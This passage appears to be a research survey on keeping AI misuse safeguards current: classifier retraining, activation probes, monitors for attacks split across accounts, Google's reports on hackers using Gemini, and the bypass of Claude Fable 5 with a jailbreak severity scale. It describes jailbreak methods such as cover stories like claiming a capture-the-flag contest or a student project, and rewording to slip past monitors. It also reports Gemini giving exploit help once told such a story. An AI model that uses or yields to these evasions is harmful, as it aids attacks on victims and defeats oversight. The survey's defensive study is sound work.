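The drop in cost is large and easy to measure, but the evidence that the final design is harder to beat is weaker. Testers found only one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate they would have found three or four, so the difference could be luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty terms between rounds, and the testers attacked different models. Refusals did not fall steadily. The first design in the table already had a refusal rate far below the 0.38% measured in 2025, so most of the drop came before the probe.

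Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had found one for the two-filter design, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, against which more than 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one complete success. Rules written in advance reduce the number of attacks a provider must learn from, but the provider still has to repair the filter when someone beats it, as Anthropic did with a filter on Claude Fable 5.

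### Training on misuse from live traffic

In these experiments, researchers and paid testers supplied the attacks, but Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, updates its commercial filter with attacks that got past it on customers' systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that begins when customers, Sangfor's security staff or a program that looks for unfamiliar conversations finds a gap in the filter. Staff confirm the gap and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new harmful subject, the harmless examples are similar to the harmful ones. A request for help with illegal gambling might be paired with one asking how to discourage gambling, so that the filter cannot just block the whole subject.

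The system next runs the current filter over the new examples. It keeps every example the filter gets wrong or is unsure about and discards many of the easy ones. It then trains a new filter on the examples kept from every update so far. Sangfor scores the new filter with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. The filter goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

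An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026 the company faced 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 of them. It failed on an attack in a language that the models writing the examples were weak in.

Ming and colleagues publish scores for six of the threats after every update, so readers can see how much an update for one threat helped with others. The original filter scored 52 on requests related to gambling. It scored 60 after three updates for other threats and 99 after an update with gambling examples. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, it scored 58 at the start, 69 after five unrelated updates, and 97 after the update for that disguise. The updates did help against similar attacks. When the researchers rebuilt published attacks that used the same three kinds of disguise as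 Sangfor's attackers, the final filter scored between 92 and 97 on them. A provider that learns from one attack should therefore expect good protection against variations of it and much less against unrelated attacks.

Updates can also reduce false positives. Among requests framed as role-play, the original filter caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After training on both kinds, it flagged under 2% of the harmless requests and caught nearly 98% of the harmful ones. Sangfor drew these tests from its own customers' traffic. The system handles only single requests and replies, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that develop over a long conversation.

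*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, studies long conversations. The researchers trained a probe on about 52,000 conversations in which users gave tasks to AI agents. A little over half came from deployed systems, and the rest from automated attacks and outside suppliers. A language model divided each conversation into pieces, such as one request or one action, and labelled more than a million pieces by answering a fixed series of policy questions. The labels let the probe distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it.

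The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The researchers had adjusted both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. In ordinary programming sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%. With 64 people using the model at once, the probe slowed its output by only 0.6%, although this required a fifth graphics processor in addition to the four that ran the model. However, language models caught more single cyber requests than the probe did at low rates of false alarms.

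Accuracy was still improving after a million labelled pieces, whereas Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each jailbreak. This is probably because a jailbreak often has an unusual form that a model can imitate, while attackers' cyber requests resemble defenders' requests. Alfano and colleagues also found that the probe did worse on real deployment data than on their generated conversations, so real misuse seems to include cases that generated examples leave out.

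They also replayed jailbreaks that an automated attacker had used successfully against Reflection's model. The share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe and could not adapt to it, so a determined opponent would probably do better.

### Attacks spread over many accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an experimental attack that, like GTG-1002's, consisted of small, harmless-looking jobs. A standard filter caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by AI agents.

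Their defence groups requests by meaning, as Anthropic's Clio does, but does so during the conversations. A standard filter gives each request a suspicion score, and software compares the request with running clusters of earlier requests from all users. Each cluster stores its most suspicious members. Once their combined score passes a threshold, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the current request. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are barely delayed.

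The researchers hid attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard filter caught 75% and wrongly blocked 2.7%. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard filter caught 55%, and each wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless conversations.

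Harmful conversations are much rarer in practice. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the first section's hypothetical provider would wrongly block about 150,000 of its 10 million conversations. At that scale, the monitor would be more useful for selecting conversations for a second check than for blocking users directly.

Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that rewording could scatter an attack over several clusters, so the researchers made the monitor compare each request with a group of nearby clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks it was not designed to find, because the testers kept trying variants of the same jailbreak from new accounts. A provider can therefore collect examples from failed attempts before any attack succeeds.

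The method works only when the provider can see some similarity or link between requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies against attackers who could use accounts the provider could not link. None of the policies both stopped the attacks and kept wrongful blocks low. Payment and identity checks may help more than another filter here, because they make new accounts harder to obtain.

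### How filters age

A filter can get worse without anyone changing it, because the requests it receives change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% can go unnoticed until someone checks the filter's decisions by hand. The paper proposes an alarm that compares the filter's recent scores with its scores at the time engineers calibrated it. A change in the pattern of scores suggests that the requests have changed. The alarm does not repair the filter, and an automatic correction that the researchers added often failed in their tests.

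*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small second model that estimates when a filter's decision is likely to be wrong and reverses some of those decisions. In tests with three existing filters, the second model caught as much as 81% of the unsafe content that a filter had missed. Engineers can update this small model first and retrain the filter only if that is not enough.

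Retraining requires labels, and people are slow to supply them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied ten months of dated prompts. After one month of human labels, its detector trained on its own judgements and performed as well as one given correct labels throughout. But attackers could feed such a system misleading examples. Partly for this reason, Ming and colleagues have a person start each update, even though this is slower.

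Updating a filter can also weaken its protection against old attacks. Sangfor avoids this by training each version on examples from all earlier updates. Its filter scored 96.7 on requests disguised in classical Chinese just after it was trained on them and 96.2 five updates later.

Filters that read a model's internals also become outdated when the model changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such changes by slightly shifting the numbers a model uses to encode text. Filters failed abruptly once the shift reached 1 to 2%, and their confidence scores were not a useful warning. A provider with a working filter therefore still needs to keep its labelled attack examples for retraining.

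### What another company can reuse

Those stored examples can also help other companies. A probe does not transfer to a different model, but another company could train its own probe on the same conversations. Alfano and colleagues included conversations that other models had produced. They ran the text through their own model and trained the probe on the resulting internal activity. Ming and colleagues repeated Sangfor's updates on three other base models from two model families and report that the method still worked. They also published nine test sets in Chinese and English, which other companies can use to check whether their filters have the same gaps.

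The recipient may get only a few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this problem in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using probes for spam and honesty. When they had few examples of the target behaviour, adding many examples without it worked better on average than using equal numbers of both. Providers have plenty of harmless traffic, so they can easily use this method to get more from a small set of shared attacks.

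Companies can also share written rules. Sharma and colleagues published their chemical-weapons rules, which another company could use to generate its own training examples. Some filters can apply a new rule without retraining. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) cites Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, which learned from several written definitions of harm and could then apply definitions that were not in its training data.

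Filters that learn from descriptions of behaviour may also work on models they weren't trained on. *AgentShield* (2026) trained a detector on features such as how many tools an AI agent used and of what type. After training on OpenAI's GPT models, the detector had an F1 score of 99 out of 100 on Llama and DeepSeek models and raised no false alarms. Hostile text had hijacked the agents in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on users who mean harm from the start.

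Companies also disagree about what to block. One of Sangfor's six threats was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a category that a provider in another country might define differently or not block at all. A company that receives labelled examples may therefore have to relabel them under its own rules before training a filter. The definitions probably differ less for stolen passwords or ransomware.

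## Google's reports on misuse of Gemini

Google ran a large security business long before it released its Gemini models and chatbot. Its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks government hackers, criminals and propaganda networks, and since January 2025 it has published reports on how they use AI. GTIG can start from a hacking group it already tracks and look up what the group asked Gemini, whereas a company that has only a chatbot usually starts from a suspicious conversation and tries to work out who wrote it.

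For the first report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) matched technical traces of government-backed groups with activity on Gemini. Analysts then studied the prompts with a language model's help. They found groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including over 20 Chinese groups, over 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian.

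Many of the prompts would not have triggered any filter. One North Korean group asked for cover letters, average salaries and jobs on LinkedIn. Google judged that this was probably part of North Korea's scheme to place IT workers at Western companies under false names, a judgment it could make only because it knew who was asking. This method finds only groups that Google already tracks and can recognise. Google saw little Russian use and could not tell whether Russian groups were avoiding its monitoring or preferred other models.

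### Hackers who posed as students and contestants

In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system it had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The group then said it was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking on purpose-built systems, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The group later used the same story in prompts about phishing, attacks on email services and web shells, often stating it at the start.

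Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets, then changed its classifiers and the model to resist the approach. But Google acknowledged that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. They were dangerous here because the system belonged to a victim, which the provider has to learn from a source other than the prompt.

An Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros (also known as MuddyWater), accidentally revealed details of its malware to Google while using Gemini. The group had relied on public hacking tools and wanted to write its own malware. When Gemini refused some requests, the group claimed to be a student finishing a university project or someone writing an article on cybersecurity. It then pasted in a script that received and ran encrypted commands, and asked for help with it. The script contained the encryption key and the domain of the server that controlled the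 malware, and Google used both to disrupt the wider campaign. If Google had banned the account at the first refusal, it might never have seen the script.

Refusals did not always drive attackers away. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its break-ins. Gemini refused to build tools that broke its rules, but the group kept coming back, probably because the help it could still get was useful.

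### How findings return to the classifiers and the model

Google says GTIG first disables the accounts and cloud projects behind an operation, then passes its findings to Google DeepMind, which uses them to strengthen the classifiers and the model.

Changing the model can help in ways that a ban cannot. In June 2025 GTIG found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that contained an access key for Gemini and prompted the model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version did this every hour. The developer had set the program to use the latest release of a Gemini model so that it would keep working after Google retired an old one. As a result, any new refusal training would also reach every copy of the program, including those Google had never found.

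HONESTCUE, malware that GTIG found that September, is a harder problem. It prompts Gemini for a short program that downloads and runs a file, then uses that program to install more malware. Google concluded that the prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone who had not seen the malware. If Google trained Gemini to refuse such requests, Gemini would also refuse to help programmers writing ordinary installers.

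Google gives almost no evidence that the changes worked. In the November 2025 report, it ends seven case descriptions by saying, in nearly the same words, that it has strengthened the classifiers and the model so that Gemini can refuse to help with such attacks in future. It doesn't report refusal rates from before and after the changes, or how many honest users Gemini now refuses. Kramár and colleagues published error rates for Google's cyber probes, but they measured them on test data, not on these operations.

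Later reports show attackers still trying similar cover stories. In late 2025 the Chinese group APT31 claimed to be a security researcher trying out a hacking tool. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another group, UNC2814, that asked Gemini to act as a security expert and claimed to be auditing a router. Google does not report how often these stories worked, so these cases do not prove that the changes failed. Running the capture-the-flag group's prompts on the old and new versions of Gemini would help show whether the changes worked.

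A more obvious weakness of the bans is that groups may get around them. Google found one Chinese group trying out a public script meant to register premium AI accounts automatically, pass the text-message check and cancel the subscription immediately. Another used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it easy to switch to another company's model.

### What Google sees outside the chatbot

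UNC6418, a group that Google has not attributed to any country, provides the clearest link between a conversation and an attack. In late 2025 it used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of these accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A company that only ran a chatbot would have seen the group's research but not the phishing that showed what it was for.

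Most links are weaker than this. Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect details about people in Pakistan. Its next campaign included similar targets there, but Google did not see it attack the people it had researched. GTIG also looked for the articles that propaganda groups had asked Gemini to help write, but did not find them in circulation.

Outside researchers can also uncover misuse of Gemini. ESET, a Slovak security company, discovered PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sent Gemini a description of everything on the phone's screen. Gemini replied with the place to tap, and the program tapped it. Early public reports described how the program used these replies to keep itself running. When GTIG analyzed the program, it found that its developers had probably built it for many other tasks, because they could give it a new goal each time.

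Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in its app store. Play Protect, the security scanner built into most Android phones, blocks the known versions. A company that offered only a chatbot could have closed the account but not protected the phones. Closing the account might not have stopped the program for long, because its operators could remotely send it a new Gemini key.

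GTIG also reads criminal forums, where it came across Xanthorox, a service advertised as a private, custom-built AI for writing malware. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and shut down the accounts and developer projects it could link to the service. Google's classifiers might have caught some of the individual requests, but investigators learned from the advertisement that the requests were part of a business.

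In a scam that started in December 2025, attackers got chatbots to write instructions for fixing a common computer problem that presented a command to install malware as the solution. They published the conversation using the chatbots' sharing feature and bought advertisements that led people to it. The shared pages looked trustworthy because they were on the real websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. A chatbot company can delete a shared page on its own site. Through its advertising and browser-security teams, Google could also restrict the advertisements and block the content with Safe Browsing, the service behind many browser warnings.

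Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients, provides evidence from victims. It worked on many break-ins linked to TeamPCP, a criminal group that tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to several companies' AI models. The tampered code could steal passwords and access keys. An AI provider would probably notice such a theft only when someone misused a key it had issued.

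Some of what GTIG finds does not involve Gemini. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploit let an attacker who already had a password get past the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the exploit's script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack. However, it did not identify the model, so the company that runs it may not know its safeguards failed.

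Other companies can use much of this evidence if Google shares it. Anthropic automatically banned two North Korean accounts in 2024 using indicators of this kind, some of them from Google. In February 2026 Google put indicators of compromise for its new cases in a free collection for registered users, and in May it mapped the attackers' methods to MITRE ATT&CK. Security researchers had criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report for lacking both indicators and an ATT&CK mapping.

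Google also published several of the prompts built into HONESTCUE. These could be especially useful to other providers, because copies of malware with a built-in prompt send the same text each time. A provider that stores its conversations could search them for that text in minutes, though the malware's author can easily reword it.

### How Google's judgement changed

In January 2025, Google wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". Attackers used Gemini for research, fixing code and writing, and Google saw no sign that they had developed new capabilities. Fortune (2025) pointed out that none of the government-backed groups had been seen using AI to discover new vulnerabilities in code. The zero-day of May 2026 was the first vulnerability that Google believed attackers had discovered using AI.

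Google's assessment of the threat changed gradually. In November 2025, it reported that the Russian group APT28 had used malware against Ukraine that relied on Qwen, an open language model from China, to generate commands while it ran. Google had not seen such malware in a live operation before. Three months later, Google still saw no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. In April, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Sandra Joyce, head of Google Threat Intelligence, had not yet seen fully agentic, mass-scale attacks become widespread.

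By September Google was describing much faster operations. In one, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass password theft campaign, all in under six hours. A provider is unlikely to retrain a model in that time, so what it learns from such an attack can protect only later victims. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that Google had still not seen an attack run from start to finish without human involvement.

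Google published the latest edition, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, on 16 November 2026. Google's accompanying post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Mancini (2026), writing in The Hill, explained that attackers now run AI systems that, without human involvement, continuously scan software updates, work out which flaw each update repairs and build an attack on it, which puts anyone who is slow to install the update at risk.

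Google placed the threat at what it calls Stage 5, which Mancini describes as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. "Autonomous" here may therefore mean that AI completes whole stages of the attack by itself while a person still runs the campaign.

Google's view of how AI helps attackers has changed less than the headlines it uses. In its first report, Google wrote that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume". In November 2026 its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that the new attacks exploited unfixed flaws with "much greater speed and scale" and did not depend on groundbreaking methods. The main difference is that attackers in 2024 mostly asked a chatbot for help and did the work themselves, whereas by late 2026 some had agents doing much of it.

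Part of the shift may also come from where Google looked. The first report covered government-backed groups' use of the Gemini web application, while later editions drew on malware, break-ins and other companies' models, where more advanced uses were more likely to appear. Google also has a commercial interest in the warning, since it used the November announcement to promote its AI security product.

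## The bypass of Claude Fable 5 and a shared scale of severity

In June 2026 Anthropic learned from Amazon that Amazon researchers had found a weakness in its filters and got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Within days, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. Anthropic repaired the filter in less than three weeks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating such bypasses, because it had disagreed with the government about how serious this one was.

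### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. As with the later 5.2 versions, the two were the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards in the month before release.

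Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over military use of Claude and a newer one over Glasswing. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The paper also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

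Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon promptly told Anthropic when its own researchers found the bypass. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

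On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, gave no specific details of the security concern. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

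Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work and had not exposed any ability unique to the Mythos models.

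Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings justified.

Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. However, Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said nobody had objected.

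Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, which an attacker could have obtained elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If the model behind the filter is unusually dangerous, even a minor bypass is worrying because the next one may be more serious. Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it is good evidence that this bypass did little harm but weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker could have obtained from Fable.

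That concern would justify an urgent repair more easily than a ban. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

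### The new filter and the safety margin

Anthropic worked with the government on a new version of the classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

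The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic has not published results for variations of it or for unrelated attacks. In the experiments described earlier, filters trained on one attack usually stopped variations of it but did much less against unrelated attacks. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Because that assessment applies to both, it provides little evidence of how much the repair improved them.

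The repair may also do little to stop attackers from getting this particular help. Other models, including the older Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user blocked by the filter could get the same answer from Opus 4.8 unless that model's own safeguards block the request.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how much more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had complained even before the suspension that the model was too restrictive.

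Some of that restriction is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this zone the safety margin. In an invented example, a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score above 70. The provider blocks everything above 40, which creates a safety margin from 40 to 70. An attacker then finds a phrasing that lowers every score by 20 points. A harmful request that would have scored 80 now scores 60, and the classifier still blocks it. A request that would have scored 50 now scores 30 and gets through, but it was probably harmless.

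For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. It considers all the reports it had received by the end of June, including Amazon's, to be minor jailbreaks that reached into the margin but not the harmful requests beyond it. A more serious kind, which Anthropic calls a narrow harmful jailbreak, unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic thinks making any model immune is probably impossible.

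IT Brief UK reported that Anthropic also defended its 30-day storage rule, despite the commercial cost, as a help in studying and repairing jailbreaks.

### Which requests the filter should block

When Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. Two of the list's four categories cover dual-use work, meaning work that helps both attackers and defenders.

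| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better restrict such work to trusted users |
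| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow |

Defenders also regularly do some of the prohibited work, such as testing whether a disguised program gets past their own security software. Anthropic prohibits it because the help benefits attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk category, a criminal's request can look the same as a hired tester's, so blocking the whole category turns away many professionals.

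Whether the classifiers should block a request to find vulnerabilities depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable can find a certain kind of flaw, the classifiers should block the request. Once many available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable to find and fix it. Engineers will therefore have to keep adjusting the classifiers as other models improve.

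Fraud without any hacking is outside these classifiers altogether. The invoice gang in the first section would have to trip a different filter.

### How the severity scale works

In the same publication, Anthropic set out an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. There was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to step in. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

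| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, give the same help | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
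| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain is about knowledge of hacking and ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. If a jailbreak produces ten possible exploits but only an expert can tell which one works, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

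The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were three times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

The assessor adds the factor scores unless capability gain is zero. In that case, they stop and record CJS-0, however public or easy the jailbreak is. This makes sense because a well-known jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new isn't a threat. Anthropic also adds factor scores when it ranks banned accounts, but there a zero on one factor does not cancel the others.

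An assessor may raise the calculated level if the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is a CJS-4. Getting a model to reproduce a tutorial example of SQL injection, an old method of slipping commands into a website's database, is a CJS-0.

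Anthropic's most detailed example concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that worked only for this flaw would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. But an assessor could have raised the level because the model had found an unknown critical flaw in software that so many companies use.

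Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same discovery from a model today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is a CJS-0. The rating is different even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. Each rating therefore needs a date, and a company should rate the jailbreak again when the available tools change.

When severity is measured against other tools, a jailbreak of one company's model becomes less severe if a rival releases a model of similar ability with weak safeguards, even though attackers then have more help available. Each company could reasonably rate its own jailbreaks as minor by pointing to the other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.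 This avoids the problem, since the cost of jailbreaking one model does not fall just because another company's model is easier to break.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for capability gain, which would put it at or very near CJS-0. Officials who believed it unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it higher. A shared scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to whether other available models could do the same work, which both sides could test. Anthropic ran that test, or at least published it, only after the order.

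A jailbreak's severity level should also determine how fast a company responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic has promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

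### The Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. The Forum's members include Anthropic and the three partners Anthropic had named for the draft (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). OpenAI and Meta are also members, so the Forum's version could reach developers that had no announced part in the original. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

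Ferreira lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment as grading criteria. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The list omits discoverability, which the Forum may have dropped or merged into ease of deployment.

Discoverability should arguably be treated separately, because it describes how likely attackers are to get hold of a jailbreak, not how much harm they could do with it, and it can change overnight if someone posts the technique online. Software security has faced the same difficulty. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses the proposed scale alongside CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Security teams use both with CVSS because a moderate flaw that criminals are exploiting is often more urgent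 than a severe one that nobody exploits. A single number for jailbreaks would mix severity with urgency unless companies also reported the separate scores.

### Who can report a jailbreak, and who grades it

Amazon's chief executive could take his company's finding directly to the Treasury Secretary. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that independent researchers have a much harder time reporting their findings. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release.

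In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He wrote to the company's address for such reports and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe with these buttons but can't explain how they obtained it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reasoning because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

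OpenAI and Anthropic do better, with bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Secrecy helps prevent criminals from using a jailbreak before it is fixed, but it also slows learning between companies, because a researcher whose jailbreak works on several models may not be free to warn the other developers.

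Researchers outside these programmes can report some such jailbreaks to Anthropic, so the claim that they have nowhere to report them is too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information related to biological threats. But the form does not guarantee a reply, and it covers only one of the dangers that worry Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

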